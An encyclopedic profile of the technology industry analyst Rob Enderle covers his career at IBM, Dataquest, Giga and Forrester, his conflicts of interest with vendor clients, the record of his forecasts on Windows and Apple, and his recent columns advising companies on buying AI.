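# Rob Enderle: career, commentary and writing on AI

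## What did Rob Enderle do before he founded his own firm?

Rob Enderle, an American industry analyst, spent about ten years at IBM and at ROLM, a telephone equipment maker that IBM bought. He became an analyst in the mid-1990s, at about forty, and worked for the research firms Dataquest, Giga Information Group and Forrester before founding the Enderle Group, the small advisory firm he runs, in 2003. Most people who recognise his name know it from the news. Reporters call him for comment when a large computer company does something surprising, and he writes opinion columns for trade publications, many of them now about AI.

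### The trade he joined

An industry analyst studies a market's products and companies and sells research or advice about them. A financial analyst may cover the same companies, but mainly to judge their shares. Corporate computer departments pay industry analysts for help in choosing what to install. Vendors, the companies that sell the technology, pay to learn how large a market is and how their rivals are doing. So an analyst quoted in the newspaper about a vendor's products often has that vendor as a client. In a newspaper profile, *Enderle, analyst extraordinaire, is everywhere in Silicon Valley*, Cassidy (2009) called this conflict of interest inherent.

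The firms Enderle worked for differed in what they sold and to whom. Dataquest, in San Jose, compiled market statistics. Dataquest (1995) listed research programs for "information technology companies", meaning mostly vendors, on subjects ranging from semiconductors to document management. One program covered client/server computing, in which desktop machines draw on shared central ones. Dataquest (1996) charged $2,495 for a single report on the semiconductor market, with two years of market shares and forecasts to 2000.

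Gideon Gartner, who built the much larger Gartner Group, had made a business of selling continuing advice. Computer History Museum's *Gideon Gartner* explains that a consultancy works by the project, while an advisory firm has a standing contract that gives clients written research and time with the analysts, mainly to help them decide. Gartner could no longer use his own name when he started again in 1995, so he took the first two letters of his first name and of his surname and called the new firm Giga, according to University of Minnesota's *Remembering Gideon Gartner*. In IT Market Strategy's *A Visit With Gideon Gartner* (2010), a former Giga analyst remembered its "one seat gets all" licence, a single subscription to everything when firms usually sold each subject separately.

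Giga wrote more for the people who ran computer departments than for marketers, according to InternetNews' *Forrester Grabs Giga as Research Sector Shrinks*. Forrester, which George Colony founded in 1983, concentrated on emerging technology. It was known for opinionated, easy-to-read research, according to Information Age's *Forrester buys Giga for $50m* (2003).

### How good the record is

Much of the published information about Enderle's early career comes from columns he wrote decades later. Press reports from the time place him at Dataquest in 1995, Giga in 1998 and Forrester in 2003, but the details of his years at ROLM and IBM come from his own accounts and the short biographies published with his columns.

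Those biographies differ on his bachelor's degree. Network World's *Rob Enderle* lists it as business, and the CIO version lists it as manpower management. These could be two names for one degree, since manpower management is an old term for personnel work, which business schools teach, but that is a guess. Both also list an associate degree in merchandising and an MBA, and Cassidy adds that the MBA came from Long Beach State.

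IT Business Edge's *Rob Enderle* lists companies he "worked for and with", including Microsoft, Dell, IBM and ROLM. IBM and ROLM employed him, but others were clients, and the list doesn't distinguish between the two.

The same claim about Enderle can also appear in several places without anyone having checked it. The short biography of him in UPI's *Sci-Tech-Talk* is Wikipedia text, and his current author page at Torque News refers readers to Wikipedia for more.

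### ROLM and IBM

When Enderle first moved to Silicon Valley, he took a job at ROLM, which made telephone exchanges for offices. People at the company feared that IBM would buy it and kill it. Enderle (2014) says in *How Apple and IBM Could Successfully Merge* that, at his interview, ROLM reassured him with a contract in which IBM promised never to do so. IBM bought ROLM six months later, just before his profit sharing was to begin, and abolished profit sharing. He gives no year, but Enderle (2020) says in *The Life Changing Launch of Windows 95* that he spent ten years at IBM before leaving in 1994, which would put the purchase around 1984.

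At IBM, Enderle worked in finance, internal audit, competitive analysis, marketing, security and planning, all within the executive resource program, according to Network World. Much of this involved reviewing other people's work, since internal auditors check their own company's books and procedures for errors and fraud, and competitive analysts examine rivals in much the same way. In *Broadcom Qualcomm Merger*, Enderle (2017) also recalled running an IBM team that dealt with problems after acquisitions.

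Siemens later acquired ROLM from IBM. In *Dell vs. Intel and the Acquisition Process*, Enderle (2018) wrote that he went through both takeovers while working for ROLM in internal audit and in market and business analysis. In his other account, however, he left IBM in 1994. He may have moved from ROLM to IBM at some point.

Enderle has repeatedly returned to ROLM in his writing when one technology company buys another. He argues that companies tend to make acquisitions in markets they want to enter but don't understand, then put their own managers in charge. In his account, these managers know little about the market and have often never handled an acquisition, so they damage the acquired company, panic, and start laying off staff. He recommends that the parent first work out what makes the acquired company valuable and protect it, replacing only functions such as accounting or logistics that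 the parent does better.

He credits Dell with the best version of this process and traces the original to IBM. In *IBM Completes Red Hat Acquisition*, Enderle (2019) writes that people at IBM rewrote the rules out of frustration with the old ones. For that reason, he expected Red Hat, an open-source software company, to fare better under IBM than ROLM had. He also expected Watson, IBM's AI system, to help Red Hat's managers make better decisions. The argument seems sensible, as far as a handful of cases can support it. Dell is on the list of companies he has worked for or with, but so is Intel, which comes off very badly in the same 2018 column.

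Enderle has also kept an auditor's suspicion of accounts. In *HP vs. Autonomy*, Enderle (2012) introduced himself as a former IBM internal auditor and discussed HP's allegation that Autonomy, a British software company it had bought, had misstated its finances. He thought HP could hardly have found the problem before the purchase, and concluded that a buyer should not rely on a target's published accounts even when the target is a listed company. In the 2017 column, he applied the same suspicion to Broadcom, arguing that when a company makes acquisitions in quick succession, nobody can trust its books until the accountants catch up.

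### Dataquest and the Windows 95 forecast

Enderle moved to Dataquest in November 1994, according to his Datamation column *The Windows 95 25th Anniversary* (2020). Later biographies describe his field there as client/server software. By his own account, he and Paul Cubbage were the two analysts who covered operating systems. The service had few subscribers, and Enderle had a low opinion of its reports, which grouped systems as 8, 16 or 32-bit and so didn't show how individual products such as DOS or NetWare were doing.

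He and Cubbage replaced this with the firm's first five-year forecast of operating system sales. Cubbage had a projection model that worked well with enough accurate data, and Enderle supplied data. He says he remembered much of it from IBM, where he had controlled a large research budget and led the West Coast side of a failed attempt to spin off the software business. He also knew that IBM had pulled the budget for OS/2, its rival to Windows. He does not say whether IBM considered any of this confidential. Enderle and Cubbage predicted that Windows would win and that the Macintosh system, Unix, NetWare, OS/2 and DOS would all decline sharply.

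*Windows 95 Set to Break Retail Records* (English, 1995), published the month before the launch, includes some of Enderle's sales forecasts. He told English that Microsoft would sell more than 29 million copies of Windows 95 by the end of the year, about 14 million on new PCs and 15 million as upgrades and other sales. He expected yearly sales to pass 62 million in 1996 and to keep growing, to 83 million the next year and 109 million the year after that.

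Microsoft was more cautious. Jeff Sanderson, a general manager there, spoke of 4 to 5 million upgrade packages in the first three months and potentially 12 million in the first year. Enderle's forecast for the four months to December, which covered upgrades and other sales, was higher than Microsoft's upgrade figure for the first year, and he worried that his estimate for the opening months was too low.

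His forecast was too high. Bloomberg's *Lower Estimate for Shipments of Windows 95* (1995) reported that in mid-November Dataquest cut its forecast for the year from 30 million copies to fewer than 20 million because sales were slower than expected. Enderle concedes in his 2020 column that the Windows projections were overstated. He says they relied on Microsoft's huge marketing budget, which the company nearly eliminated before the launch period ended. In July 1995, he had attributed the coming rush mainly to the long wait since the last major version of Windows. Both explanations could be true. He also says that the declines he forecast for the other systems proved far more accurate, and on desktop PCs, at least, he was right about the direction.

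The forecast made him known. Enderle says he warned a contact at IBM that he was about to write off OS/2, and she told him nobody cared about Dataquest. The report then made front pages, partly because colleagues on Dataquest's hardware side publicly dismissed it. IBM flew him to New York to face a room of OS/2 engineers, who sided with him.

Novell, the maker of NetWare, reacted differently. Its marketing chief threatened to withdraw the company's funding unless Enderle changed the report. Novell was not actually a client, but the next day the same executive dropped off a cheque for $75,000 to become one. Enderle says he never changed the report. These stories are his own recollections from 25 years later, and around the time he told them he also dated the Windows 95 launch to 15 August, nine days early. But if the Novell story is even roughly right, it shows how a vendor that dislikes a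 piece of research can put pressure on an analyst, either by threatening to withdraw money or by offering it.

The same year, Enderle told Bill Gates's staff about a serious problem that he now says he should not have shared and that would have cost Microsoft millions. Gates corrected it and named Enderle as the source. Enderle's boss expected him to lose his job by the weekend, but a letter of commendation from Gates to Dataquest's chief executive saved his job. Enderle thanked Gates again in print in 2020, and in TechSpective's *The Lost Lessons of Windows 95* (2015) he credited Windows 95 with creating his career as an analyst.

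Enderle also cites the aftermath of the launch as an example of a kind of mistake he sums up as "right data, wrong conclusion." Buyers flooded Microsoft's support lines and sat on hold for hours, so the head of support shortened the queue. The long waits disappeared, but callers now got a busy signal, and Microsoft lost its only measure of how many people it was failing to help.

### Giga, Forrester and the move to independence

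Enderle believes Giga recruited him because the Windows report had made him famous. The Wikipedia text at UPI says he helped launch the company, but that doesn't fit the dates well. Gartner founded Giga in 1995, and Enderle was still speaking for Dataquest that July. He may well have been an early hire instead.

Computable (1998), a Dutch trade publication, described him as Giga's technology director. At Giga's conference in Arizona that year, he told clients to skip Windows NT 5.0, Microsoft's forthcoming operating system for businesses, and wait for a later version. He said it was the largest software product Giga had looked at, with more than 30 million lines of code, and that over 80 percent of its kernel, the central part, was new. He wanted other people to find the faults first, and he expected a much more stable version, or a set of repairs, within one to two years.

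This recommendation took no great daring, since Gartner's analysts were giving similar advice and large Dutch users such as the Amsterdam stock exchange were already holding back. But unlike the Dataquest forecast, which estimated units, it advised buyers, and this time it went against Microsoft.

Vendors used such advice. In January 1999 Novell pointed journalists to a report in which Giga estimated that moving entirely to Windows NT Server 4.0 would cost two to three times as much as upgrading to Novell's own NetWare 5.0. The Register's *Windows NT could triple enterprise upgrade costs* (1999) reported the findings with some amusement about their source.

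Enderle's biographies give his eventual rank, at Giga and then at Forrester, as senior research fellow. He moved to Forrester when it took over Giga. On 21 January 2003, Forrester (2003) announced that it would buy Giga for $4.75 a share in cash, gaining its research for computer departments and about 900 client relationships. Gartner, which still owned 17 percent of Giga, agreed to sell its stake. Forrester (2003) dated the completion to 28 February 2003 in its guidance for investors, so some accounts of Enderle's career are wrong to date the takeover to 2002.

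In 2018, Enderle wrote that Forrester's handling of Giga was "like watching children run with scissors", and he complained that analyst firms do not listen to their own analysts. He usually advises people whose employer is acquired to leave quickly unless the new managers clearly know what they are doing. He left within ten months of Giga's acquisition, but he does not connect his departure with this advice.

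Press coverage from 2003 suggests that Enderle started his firm in the second half of that year. TechSpot's *Microsoft lands big contract from Army* identifies him as a Forrester analyst and reports his comment that the US Army had evidently decided Microsoft's security was sufficient. The Army placed that order on 30 May 2003, according to Nextgov's *Army consolidates Microsoft buys* (2003), so he was probably still at Forrester at the start of the summer. On 7 October, Chaffin (2003) called him an analyst "of the Giga Information Group", but this may have been an old label, since Enderle was by then writing for the website TechNewsWorld. On 10 December, The Mac Observer's *Rob Enderle Simply Has To Be The Worst Tech Analyst* (2003) described him as the head of a one-man firm called the Enderle Group. Both columns attack his opinions of Apple, but they are reliable enough for dating the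 firm.

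## Why is he quoted so often, and how independent and accurate is he?

By the end of 2003 Enderle no longer worked for a large research firm, but reporters kept calling him. Mike Cassidy, a columnist at the San Jose Mercury News, spent part of a day with him in January 2009 to find out why. Enderle told Cassidy that he got into reporters' Rolodexes while he worked for the big firms, and that going independent and surviving gives you credibility. Cassidy summed up the rest of Enderle's method as returning calls and being right more often than wrong.

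When a big story broke, Enderle took a call every 15 to 30 minutes for about five hours, sometimes starting before dawn with reporters on the East Coast or in Israel. Local television stations then sent trucks. One day he was up at four for a Fox News interview, but the feed went dead after 20 seconds. That afternoon a CNBC Asia anchor asked him about the Macworld trade show, then about the stock market and layoffs at Alcoa, an aluminium producer.

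Enderle isn't paid directly for being quoted, but Cassidy notes that visibility helps an analyst's business, and Enderle said reporters' questions sometimes gave him ideas. According to a study reported by GeekWire, the relationship between analysts and technology writers is symbiotic, since an analyst's quote makes an article look more authoritative and independent.

### What the counts measure

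Enderle told Cassidy that in a good year he would "probably hit 3,500" quotes, or nearly ten a day. He said a day with a big story brought 10 to 20 calls, but most days can't have been that busy, so his estimate probably counts a remark several times when a wire service sends the story to many newspapers. The figure shows that reporters found him useful and easy to reach, but it doesn't measure his accuracy.

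In a more systematic count, the firm Apollo Research ranked 3,960 analysts in December 2020 by how often the media had quoted them that year. (The firm is not the AI safety organisation of the same name, which dates from 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research*.) Enderle came third, behind Patrick Moorhead and Holger Mueller, and he had also made Apollo's list in 2017. eWeek's *Top 10 Technology Analysts of 2020* (2020) presented the ranking as proof that eWeek, where Enderle was a regular columnist, carried some of the finest analysts in the world. Apollo said only that these analysts had "really nailed the volume of coverage."

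In Enderle's current biography at Torque News, the ranking has become "Top 10 IT Analyst in the World". The same page claims that he has ranked first in press coverage since 1995. Rixstep, a website hostile to him, has a copy of his 2005 biography with the same claim. Neither version identifies who ranked him. He may have been first in some years, but by Apollo's count he wasn't in 2020. ARInsights' *Top 100 Market Amplifiers* (2026) ranks analysts by their wider public reach, including blogs, social media and talks, and Enderle is outside its top ten.

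### The complaint about reporters

Some of Enderle's best-known critics have been at least as annoyed with the people who quote him. In February 2002, Dave Winer, a software developer and early blogger, wrote about a Seattle-area columnist who had quoted Enderle, then at Giga, on an executive's departure from Microsoft. Winer had admired her because she seemed to have her own sources inside the company. He thought Enderle would comment on anything, including subjects he knew nothing about, and took his name in a story as a sign that the "reporter is out of ideas and has decided to cut corners." A reader of a Linux news site preserved the posts in *Dave Winer on Enderle* (kmself, 2003).

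In a 2003 post about Enderle, John Gruber, who writes the Apple weblog Daring Fireball, discussed a Reuters story about a rumour that cheaper iPods were coming. The reporter had repeated the rumour from another site and called Enderle, who said the odds favoured a player with flash memory. Gruber believed that flash then cost far more than a small hard disk of the same capacity, so the reporter should have asked why Apple would put a more expensive part in a cheaper product. He argued that the quote made the article sound credible but less accurate. The iPod mini, which Apple announced in January 2004, used a hard disk.

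When Computerworld quoted Enderle in February 2007, Gruber (2007) blamed the reporter by name. This seems fair where the reporter could have tested the remark with one more question, as in the iPod story, but it is weaker as a general rule. Enderle had given odds about an unannounced product, and a reader could see that he was guessing. But one line in a news story rarely leaves room for his reasons, so the reader has little except his job title by which to judge the guess.

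### The columns

Enderle has more room to explain his reasoning in his columns. He was writing for TechNewsWorld by December 2003, and it still publishes him. He wrote for LinuxInsider in 2004, for Digital Trends in 2006 and 2007, and for TG Daily in September 2007. Datamation ran twelve of his columns between September 2008 and February 2009, about one every two weeks, and was still publishing him in 2020. He wrote for IT Business Edge in 2013 and eWeek in 2020. His author page at Network World, one of several IDG publications, also lists USA Herald, TechSpective and TMCnet.

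Columns differ from the research that analysts sell. Dataquest's subscribers could check its yearly forecasts against sales, whereas a column is free to read, usually short, and need not include any data. In *Windows Vista*, a TechNewsWorld column labeled "Opinion" from August 2005, Enderle described one future in which Microsoft's next operating system set records and another in which it failed miserably, then said the result would probably fall somewhere in between. He also listed signs to watch for, such as whether companies set aside money in 2006 for a large installation in 2007. This approach is useful to someone planning a budget, but it makes the forecast harder to judge right or wrong afterwards.

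### Clients and disclosure

Cassidy named Cisco, Microsoft and Intel among Enderle's clients, and the Torque News biography lists Microsoft, Dell, Intel and Lenovo. Reporters ask him about these companies, and he also writes about them.

He described two safeguards to Cassidy. A business manager negotiates his contracts, so he doesn't have to argue about money with people whose products he may have to criticise. He also works almost entirely on retainer, a regular fee for continuing advice. An analyst who depends on separate projects is easier to influence, because a vendor can decide whether to offer the next job based on what the analyst says. Enderle acknowledged that the arrangement was imperfect but said it was "the best I've been able to devise."

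The retainer reduces that kind of pressure, but a client can still decline to renew. The business manager helps less, because Enderle knows who his clients are and names them in his biographies. Neither safeguard ensures that readers of a particular article know Enderle has a financial tie to the company in it.

No published disclosure policy for the Enderle Group is easy to find. Readers can look up his ties in his biographies, although the older ones mix clients with former employers. The Vista column discusses Microsoft, Intel and AMD, and suggests that AMD would take laptop sales from Intel if demand for Vista grew. All three companies were listed in his 2005 biography, but the column mentions none of these ties, and its endnote describes the Enderle Group only as a consultancy. He was more open in a 2004 column in the TechNewsWorld archive, where he told readers that he had gone to a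 motor race in Indianapolis as AMD's guest.

The problem extends beyond Enderle. SiliconANGLE's *Behind the research curtain* (2025) describes "pay-to-play" as widespread in the analyst business and says it leaves technology buyers to look out for themselves.

Friendship can also influence an analyst. In a 2013 column for IT Business Edge, excerpted by MacDailyNews, Enderle recalled that Steve Ballmer had met privately with him and a few other analysts to ask for advice on becoming Microsoft's president. He wrote that he had thought of Ballmer as a friend in 1999 and still did, "but I may be delusional." He had also defended Microsoft against accusations that it overcharged, disrespected its customers and sold insecure products, in an InternetWeek piece excerpted in OSNews' *Editorial on Microsoft*. A reader who knew this might expect him to go easy on the company.

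### The quarrel over Windows Vista

Some of Microsoft's internal emails can be used to check that suspicion. A judge unsealed them in mid-November 2008 in a class action over the "Windows Vista Capable" stickers on new PCs, according to Internet News' *HP to Microsoft* (2008). Many of those PCs could run only a stripped-down version of Vista without its main visual features.

The emails to and from Enderle date from August 2005, months before the stickers appeared, and concern Microsoft's plan to sell Vista in several editions. Dell had complained about the plan at a meeting with analysts and journalists. Enderle passed the complaints on to Barry Goffe, a Microsoft executive, and added his own. CRN's *Dell, Enderle Have Cameos As Cassandras In 'Vista Capable' E-mails* gives the fullest account. Enderle warned that Microsoft was promoting Aero Glass, Vista's new interface, so heavily that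 customers would feel cheated when they bought an edition without it, and he made up some of the headlines he expected.

Goffe thought Dell had turned Enderle against the plan. He told colleagues that Enderle was "just dug in and not willing to acknowledge reality". The journalist Todd Bishop published part of the exchange that November. In an extract in Linux Today's *Microsoft, Rob Enderle, and Their Conflicting Perceptions of Reality*, Goffe says no analyst had ever left him so flummoxed. The next day Enderle took the matter to Ballmer.

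Enderle turned out to be largely right, and CRN judged that many of his warnings came true. Goffe had dismissed his criticism of the Ultimate edition, but in July 2007 Goffe had to apologise publicly to its buyers because Microsoft had not delivered the extras it promised. In 2024, GeekWire's *Business lessons from Windows Vista* revisited the emails and described delays, bugs, compatibility problems and general indifference from users.

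In this case, Enderle's ties to Microsoft did not make him agree with the company. He was blunt with it in private, and that same month he told TechNewsWorld's readers that success for Vista was "the long shot".

But CRN also found conduct it considered questionable. Dell had apparently broken a confidentiality agreement with Microsoft by discussing the editions with analysts. Enderle then ignored a separate agreement with Dell by reporting its complaints to Microsoft. CRN was more troubled by an email to Goffe and Microsoft's public relations firm in which Enderle seemed to offer to counter negative opinions of Vista as best he could, although he apparently held many of them himself. The article includes no reply from him. If CRN read the email correctly, he was offering to help with a company's publicity while reporters were calling him for an outside view of its products, a conflict that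 a retainer and a business manager do not address.

### Apple's "ugly" quarter

The Vista column also contained Enderle's most easily tested mistake. Apple had announced in June 2005 that it would move its Macintosh computers to Intel's x86 chips. Enderle thought buyers would wait for the new machines, and wrote that recent surveys showed demand for Apple's existing products "dropping like a rock".

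Enderle didn't name the surveys. In *Enderle*, a column for the Apple news site MacDailyNews, SteveJack (2005) looked for some and found the opposite. In a ChangeWave survey of 1,809 technology and business executives, 19 percent said the Intel announcement made them more likely to buy an Apple computer, and 3 percent said less likely. SteveJack also cited strong spring sales.

Enderle replied a week later, in a passage quoted in MacDailyNews' *Big surprise*. He said the published sales figures came from before the announcement, and that he was relying on surveys of buying intent commissioned by financial firms, which he had no right to share. He granted that such studies are often unreliable, but said this one had correctly predicted a strong previous quarter. If it was right again, he said, the fourth quarter "should be ugly for Apple." His point about the spring sales was good, since most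 of that quarter came before the announcement, but it didn't answer the ChangeWave result.

Apple (2006) then reported the highest revenue and profit in its history for the quarter ending 31 December. Compared with a year earlier, it shipped 20 percent more Macs (1,254,000) and about three times as many iPods (14 million).

Enderle may have been partly right about the mechanism, since some buyers probably did wait. Mac shipments had grown 48 percent in the quarter before the holidays, then barely rose from that quarter to the next. The holiday quarter also had 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so growth in weekly Mac sales was closer to 11 percent. But sales still grew, so his forecast of a collapse was wrong.

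### The move to Intel and the iPhone

In 2002, Enderle predicted that Apple's technical disadvantage would force it to adopt x86 chips by the end of 2003. Apple announced the switch in June 2005 and sold the first x86 Macs in 2006.

Some readers told Gruber that he owed Enderle an apology. Gruber (2007) refused and listed other forecasts that had come true late. Enderle had expected an iPod that played video in January 2003, and it arrived in October 2005. The flash-memory iPod he expected in January 2004 came a year later. Gruber argues that two years is a long time when looking ahead and seems short only in hindsight. He is right for someone deciding which computer to buy in 2002, but a supplier planning five years ahead could still have profited from knowing the direction.

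Enderle also argued more broadly, in Gruber's 2003 summary, that Apple was doomed unless it made computers compatible with Windows PCs and competed with Dell on style. This has held up less well than the chip forecast. Apple had its record quarter before it sold any Intel Macs, largely because of the iPod. Enderle was closer in spring 2004, when he suggested that Apple might be dying as a PC company while being reborn as a multimedia company. He was right about multimedia, but Mac sales were growing quickly by 2005.

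Enderle expressed doubts about the iPhone in Digital Trends in January 2007, months before it went on sale. He compared it with the LG Prada, another touchscreen phone. PC Perspective's *Apple versus LG versus Ruckus* (2007) summarised the case for the Prada: it would be out sooner and did not tie buyers to a contract with Cingular, the iPhone's American network. According to Gruber, Enderle called the Prada the better phone and discussed everything except the software, which was the whole point of the iPhone. Gruber also says Enderle expected Ruckus, a music service for students, to bring down Apple's iTunes Store by 2009.

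By November, the Prada and the iPhone could be tested in use. Consumer Reports' *Smart phones* found "fairly serious drawbacks" in the Prada and rated the iPhone the best of the three multimedia phones it tested, but found none of them great for making calls. Ruckus closed in early 2009, while the iTunes Store stayed open.

Enderle did notice important gaps in Apple's product line. In his December 2003 column, he complained that Apple had no smartphone and nothing like Microsoft's Tablet PC. The Mac Observer replied, correctly, that the Tablet PC was selling poorly, and argued that Steve Jobs had judged these markets better than Enderle had. Apple later made a fortune from phones and tablets, but they were very unlike the products Enderle wanted it to copy.

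### Who kept the score

Most of these misses are about Apple because Apple enthusiasts collected them. The Mac Observer kept an "Apple Death Knell Counter" of predictions that the company would fail, and MacDailyNews linked its articles about Enderle to lists of earlier ones. The enthusiasts had little reason to record what he got right, or what he said about printers and servers.

Linux users also criticized Enderle. In 2004 he wrote that SCO, a software company suing IBM over Linux, had privately convinced him that it had "a strong chance" of winning. That August he gave a speech called "Free Software and the Idiots Who Buy It" at SCO's conference. In *Logical Critique of Enderle's SCO Forum Keynote*, Wehneman accused him of faulty logic and of blaming free-software supporters for physical threats without proof. Enderle replied in *Free as in Freedom* (2004) that people were misquoting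 him and that he had called only some buyers of free software idiots. SCO filed for bankruptcy in September 2007 without having won its case.

In a column that MacDailyNews (2005) excerpted, Enderle said he had warned Apple in 1994 to take Windows 95 seriously and had accurately forecast the decline that followed. The Dataquest forecast did get the direction right.

Nobody appears to have measured the accuracy of his whole record. The examples here come mostly from people who were already angry with him, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Calculating one would require going through his columns in order, deciding which sentences count as forecasts before looking up what happened, and including the routine forecasts about Dell and HP that his critics ignored.

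## How did AI become a central theme of his work?

Enderle covered AI occasionally in the 2010s and regularly from 2023, when Microsoft began adding generative AI (which produces text, images or code on request) to its office software. He had been covering Microsoft for nearly thirty years, and most of the other companies he follows were soon selling AI too. Much of his writing since then advises businesses on how to buy it.

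### The turn in 2022 and 2023

Around 2016, Enderle complained on TechNewsWorld that people had more data and computing power than ever but still based their decisions largely on how they felt. He has kept returning to the idea that computers should help people decide, as in 2019, when he hoped IBM's Watson would improve the decisions of Red Hat's managers.

In *Why we must prepare for the rise of the machines*, a column dated May 2017 on the author page *Stories by Rob Enderle*, Enderle argued that every generation should prepare for automation and AI but also know how to manage without an app for everything. That spring he also wrote about Steve Ballmer's project on government spending and about why happiness matters more than pay, so AI was one topic among many.

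Enderle wrote at least two columns on AI for BigDATAwire, a trade site about data and AI, before the end of 2022. In one, *The Need to Refocus AI Priorities*, he observed that the most advanced systems either replaced a skill such as drawing or writing, or increased sales. Both columns are older than his column on the Twitter layoffs of November 2022, so they probably predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of that month.

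Microsoft announced Copilot, its AI assistant for Word, Excel and its other office programs, in March 2023. According to an unsigned summary on TechNewsWorld's opinion page, Microsoft had just done what "we expected it to do next year". Enderle certainly wrote one of the site's columns on the product, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, with a subtitle about whether readers were ready for their "personal AI".

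That December he told TechNewsWorld readers that he had "totally missed AI going vertical this year" and was wary of making more forecasts. He had noticed generative AI early but hadn't expected it to spread so fast. By late 2024 he thought Microsoft had wasted its lead. Its Copilot+ PCs run some AI features on the machine itself, and he wrote on TechNewsWorld that Microsoft had handled them so badly that it wasn't clear whether anyone used them.

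### How much of his writing is about AI?

In September 2025, BigDATAwire listed 14 columns under his name, and 12 of them were about AI. The other two were about layoffs and wiring for connected devices. The list omits at least two of his AI columns that appear under his firm's name, one about hiring and one about whether employees should own the AI tools they work with. But a site that specialises in data and AI would naturally publish columns on AI, so this count overstates his shift toward the subject.

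TechNewsWorld is a better test because it covers technology in general. Of 20 columns in his archive there from about September 2025 to early 2026, ten mention AI in their opening lines. That count misses one about Apple's deal to use Google's Gemini models, which doesn't use the term at the start. The rest were on subjects he has covered for decades, such as HP's results and Intel's attempt to recover. About half his general writing now concerns AI, and much of that is about the same companies as before.

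### Advice to companies buying AI

Enderle described three ways for a company to adopt AI in BigDATAwire's *The Three Approaches to AI Implementation* (2023). It could build a system itself, hire a service such as Lenovo's AI Innovators program, or buy IBM's watsonx, which he called AI in a box. Building a system gives a company the most freedom, but he had seen the most failures with this approach because few companies had the expertise. Lenovo offered 35 AI tools and people who understood them, but was itself fairly new to AI. He thought watsonx was the least flexible choice and possibly the most expensive at the start, but also the most mature and least risky.

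The general trade-off between freedom and risk is plausible, but Enderle gives much less support for his ranking of the products. He cites his own experience of failed projects without naming any, and he doesn't say how Lenovo's or IBM's customers had fared. IBM had announced watsonx only two months earlier, so there was hardly any record to judge, and he relied instead on IBM's long history with the original Watson. The note under the column lists IBM among the companies he has worked "for and with". It doesn't mention Lenovo, which appears in his later biography at Torque News.

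His fullest checklist for buyers is in Enderle (2024), *Why Digital Transformations Failed and AI Implementations Are Likely To*. A digital transformation is a company's attempt to rebuild its operations around software. Enderle argues that these projects, like client/server computing, disappoint because salespeople promise results before the product, the vendor or the customer is ready, and nobody checks afterwards whether the benefits arrived. He expected AI projects to disappoint for the same reasons.

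Enderle tells buyers to start with a pilot, since a company can recover from a small failure. Before the pilot, he says, they should ask for references from customers who got the promised results, find out whether the vendor uses its own product, and talk to the technical staff who installed it, who "will often be surprisingly honest with you". The contract should include measurable goals so that the buyer can spot a failing vendor early. He also says it is sometimes wiser to wait.

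This is good advice, and a buyer could use it without sharing Enderle's opinions about particular vendors. But in the same column he calls watsonx the most mature AI product on the market and says IBM's competitors are relying on sales promises. He gives no customer results to support this either. A reader who followed his checklist would have to ask IBM the same questions.

Two months later, in Enderle (2024), *The Best Strategy for AI Deployment*, he turned to what a company should do before it calls a vendor. He recalled a professor who charted direction against speed in class and said that most companies put speed first, so they only go the wrong way faster. Enderle recommends keeping three lists. The first ranks what the company needs AI to do, with reasons. The second records what AI can do at a reasonable cost, judging by other companies' successful uses. The third combines them to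 rank projects. Because needs and technology will change, he wants managers to be ready to drop a plan, however much they have already spent on it.

The second list is hard to write. Enderle says in the same column that most companies are copying others who don't know where they are going either, and that the heaviest user, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, is too unlike its customers to serve as a model. An accurate list would have been short in 2024, but its shortness might have been useful if it stopped a company from starting projects that nobody had yet made work.

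He made a similar case that month in TDWI's *The Unfortunate Decision Process That Is Leading to AI Deployment Failures* (2024), where he told buyers to start with a problem and then choose the tool. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. He had once made his chief executive's laptop useless by installing Windows 95, and he says an Intel engineer stopped a chip production line for two weeks by installing it on the machine that managed the line. His better example was fast food chains, which knew they wanted to address a shortage of staff and injuries from equipment such as deep fryers, and ran small trials first.

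None of this advice was unusual. INFORMS (2024), a professional society for operations research, also told companies that autumn to look after their data and tie AI to their business goals. Enderle mainly adds his memory of earlier booms. He recalls reports from the mid-1990s that nearly all client/server projects had failed, yet companies went on to adopt the technology almost everywhere. By his account, then, a high failure rate in the early years is a reason to buy carefully but little indication of whether the technology will eventually work.

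### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day. Froman (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek* that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington were fixated on the news.

Enderle's first response to DeepSeek, in TechNewsWorld's *DeepSeek and the High-Stakes Global AI Race*, was enthusiastic. He called the product cheaper and better, and repeated DeepSeek's claim to have spent $6 million when about $100 million was normal. That figure covered only the final training run of the underlying model, not the earlier research. He thought Nvidia was in trouble, but blamed American export controls, which kept its best chips out of China and so forced Chinese engineers to do without them. Enderle also wrote that OpenAI was suing DeepSeek, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,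 told reporters on 3 February that it had no plans to sue.

In March, he argued in *Correcting an AI Overreaction On DeepSeek, and Emphasizing the Importance of Quality* (Enderle, 2025) that the DeepSeek news had never been a problem for Nvidia. DeepSeek had used older Nvidia chips because it couldn't get new ones. Newer Nvidia chips generally run software written for older ones, and in February Nvidia had announced changes that made DeepSeek's model run faster on Blackwell, its latest chip design.

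These points are reasonable, but they don't address investors' worry that companies might need far fewer chips if good models became so cheap to train. His conclusion has held up better than his argument. Nvidia's value passed $5 trillion that autumn, though by then Enderle was calling its rise "deeply precarious".

Enderle thought everyone had missed the more important lesson, which was about quality. He argued that if AI speeds up a company's work but errors increase even faster, the people who check the work can't keep up and the faults reach customers. Only another AI would be fast enough to do the checking. He credited DeepSeek with building in a second AI for this purpose, but he cited no source, and DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model describes something else. The company rewarded the model during training for answers that simple rules could mark as correct, and the model learned to recheck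 its own steps. The argument for checking AI's work doesn't depend on the DeepSeek example, but it would be stronger if he had considered that an AI checker also makes mistakes, perhaps the same ones.

Enderle ended by advising readers to distrust early reports of any AI breakthrough because few of the people writing them know what is going on, a criticism that also applies to his own February column.

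### The 85 percent and the IBM figures

Enderle's advice relies on two sets of numbers, and neither is easy to trace. He cites an 85 percent failure rate in three columns without naming a source, and he applies it to something different each time. In *The Best Strategy for AI Deployment*, it is the historical rate of "AI failure". Six days later, at TDWI, he cited unnamed "reports" that 85 to 90 percent of deployments fail. By March 2025, he was writing that 85 percent of "AI models" fail, which is a different claim because a model can work well in a project that fails.

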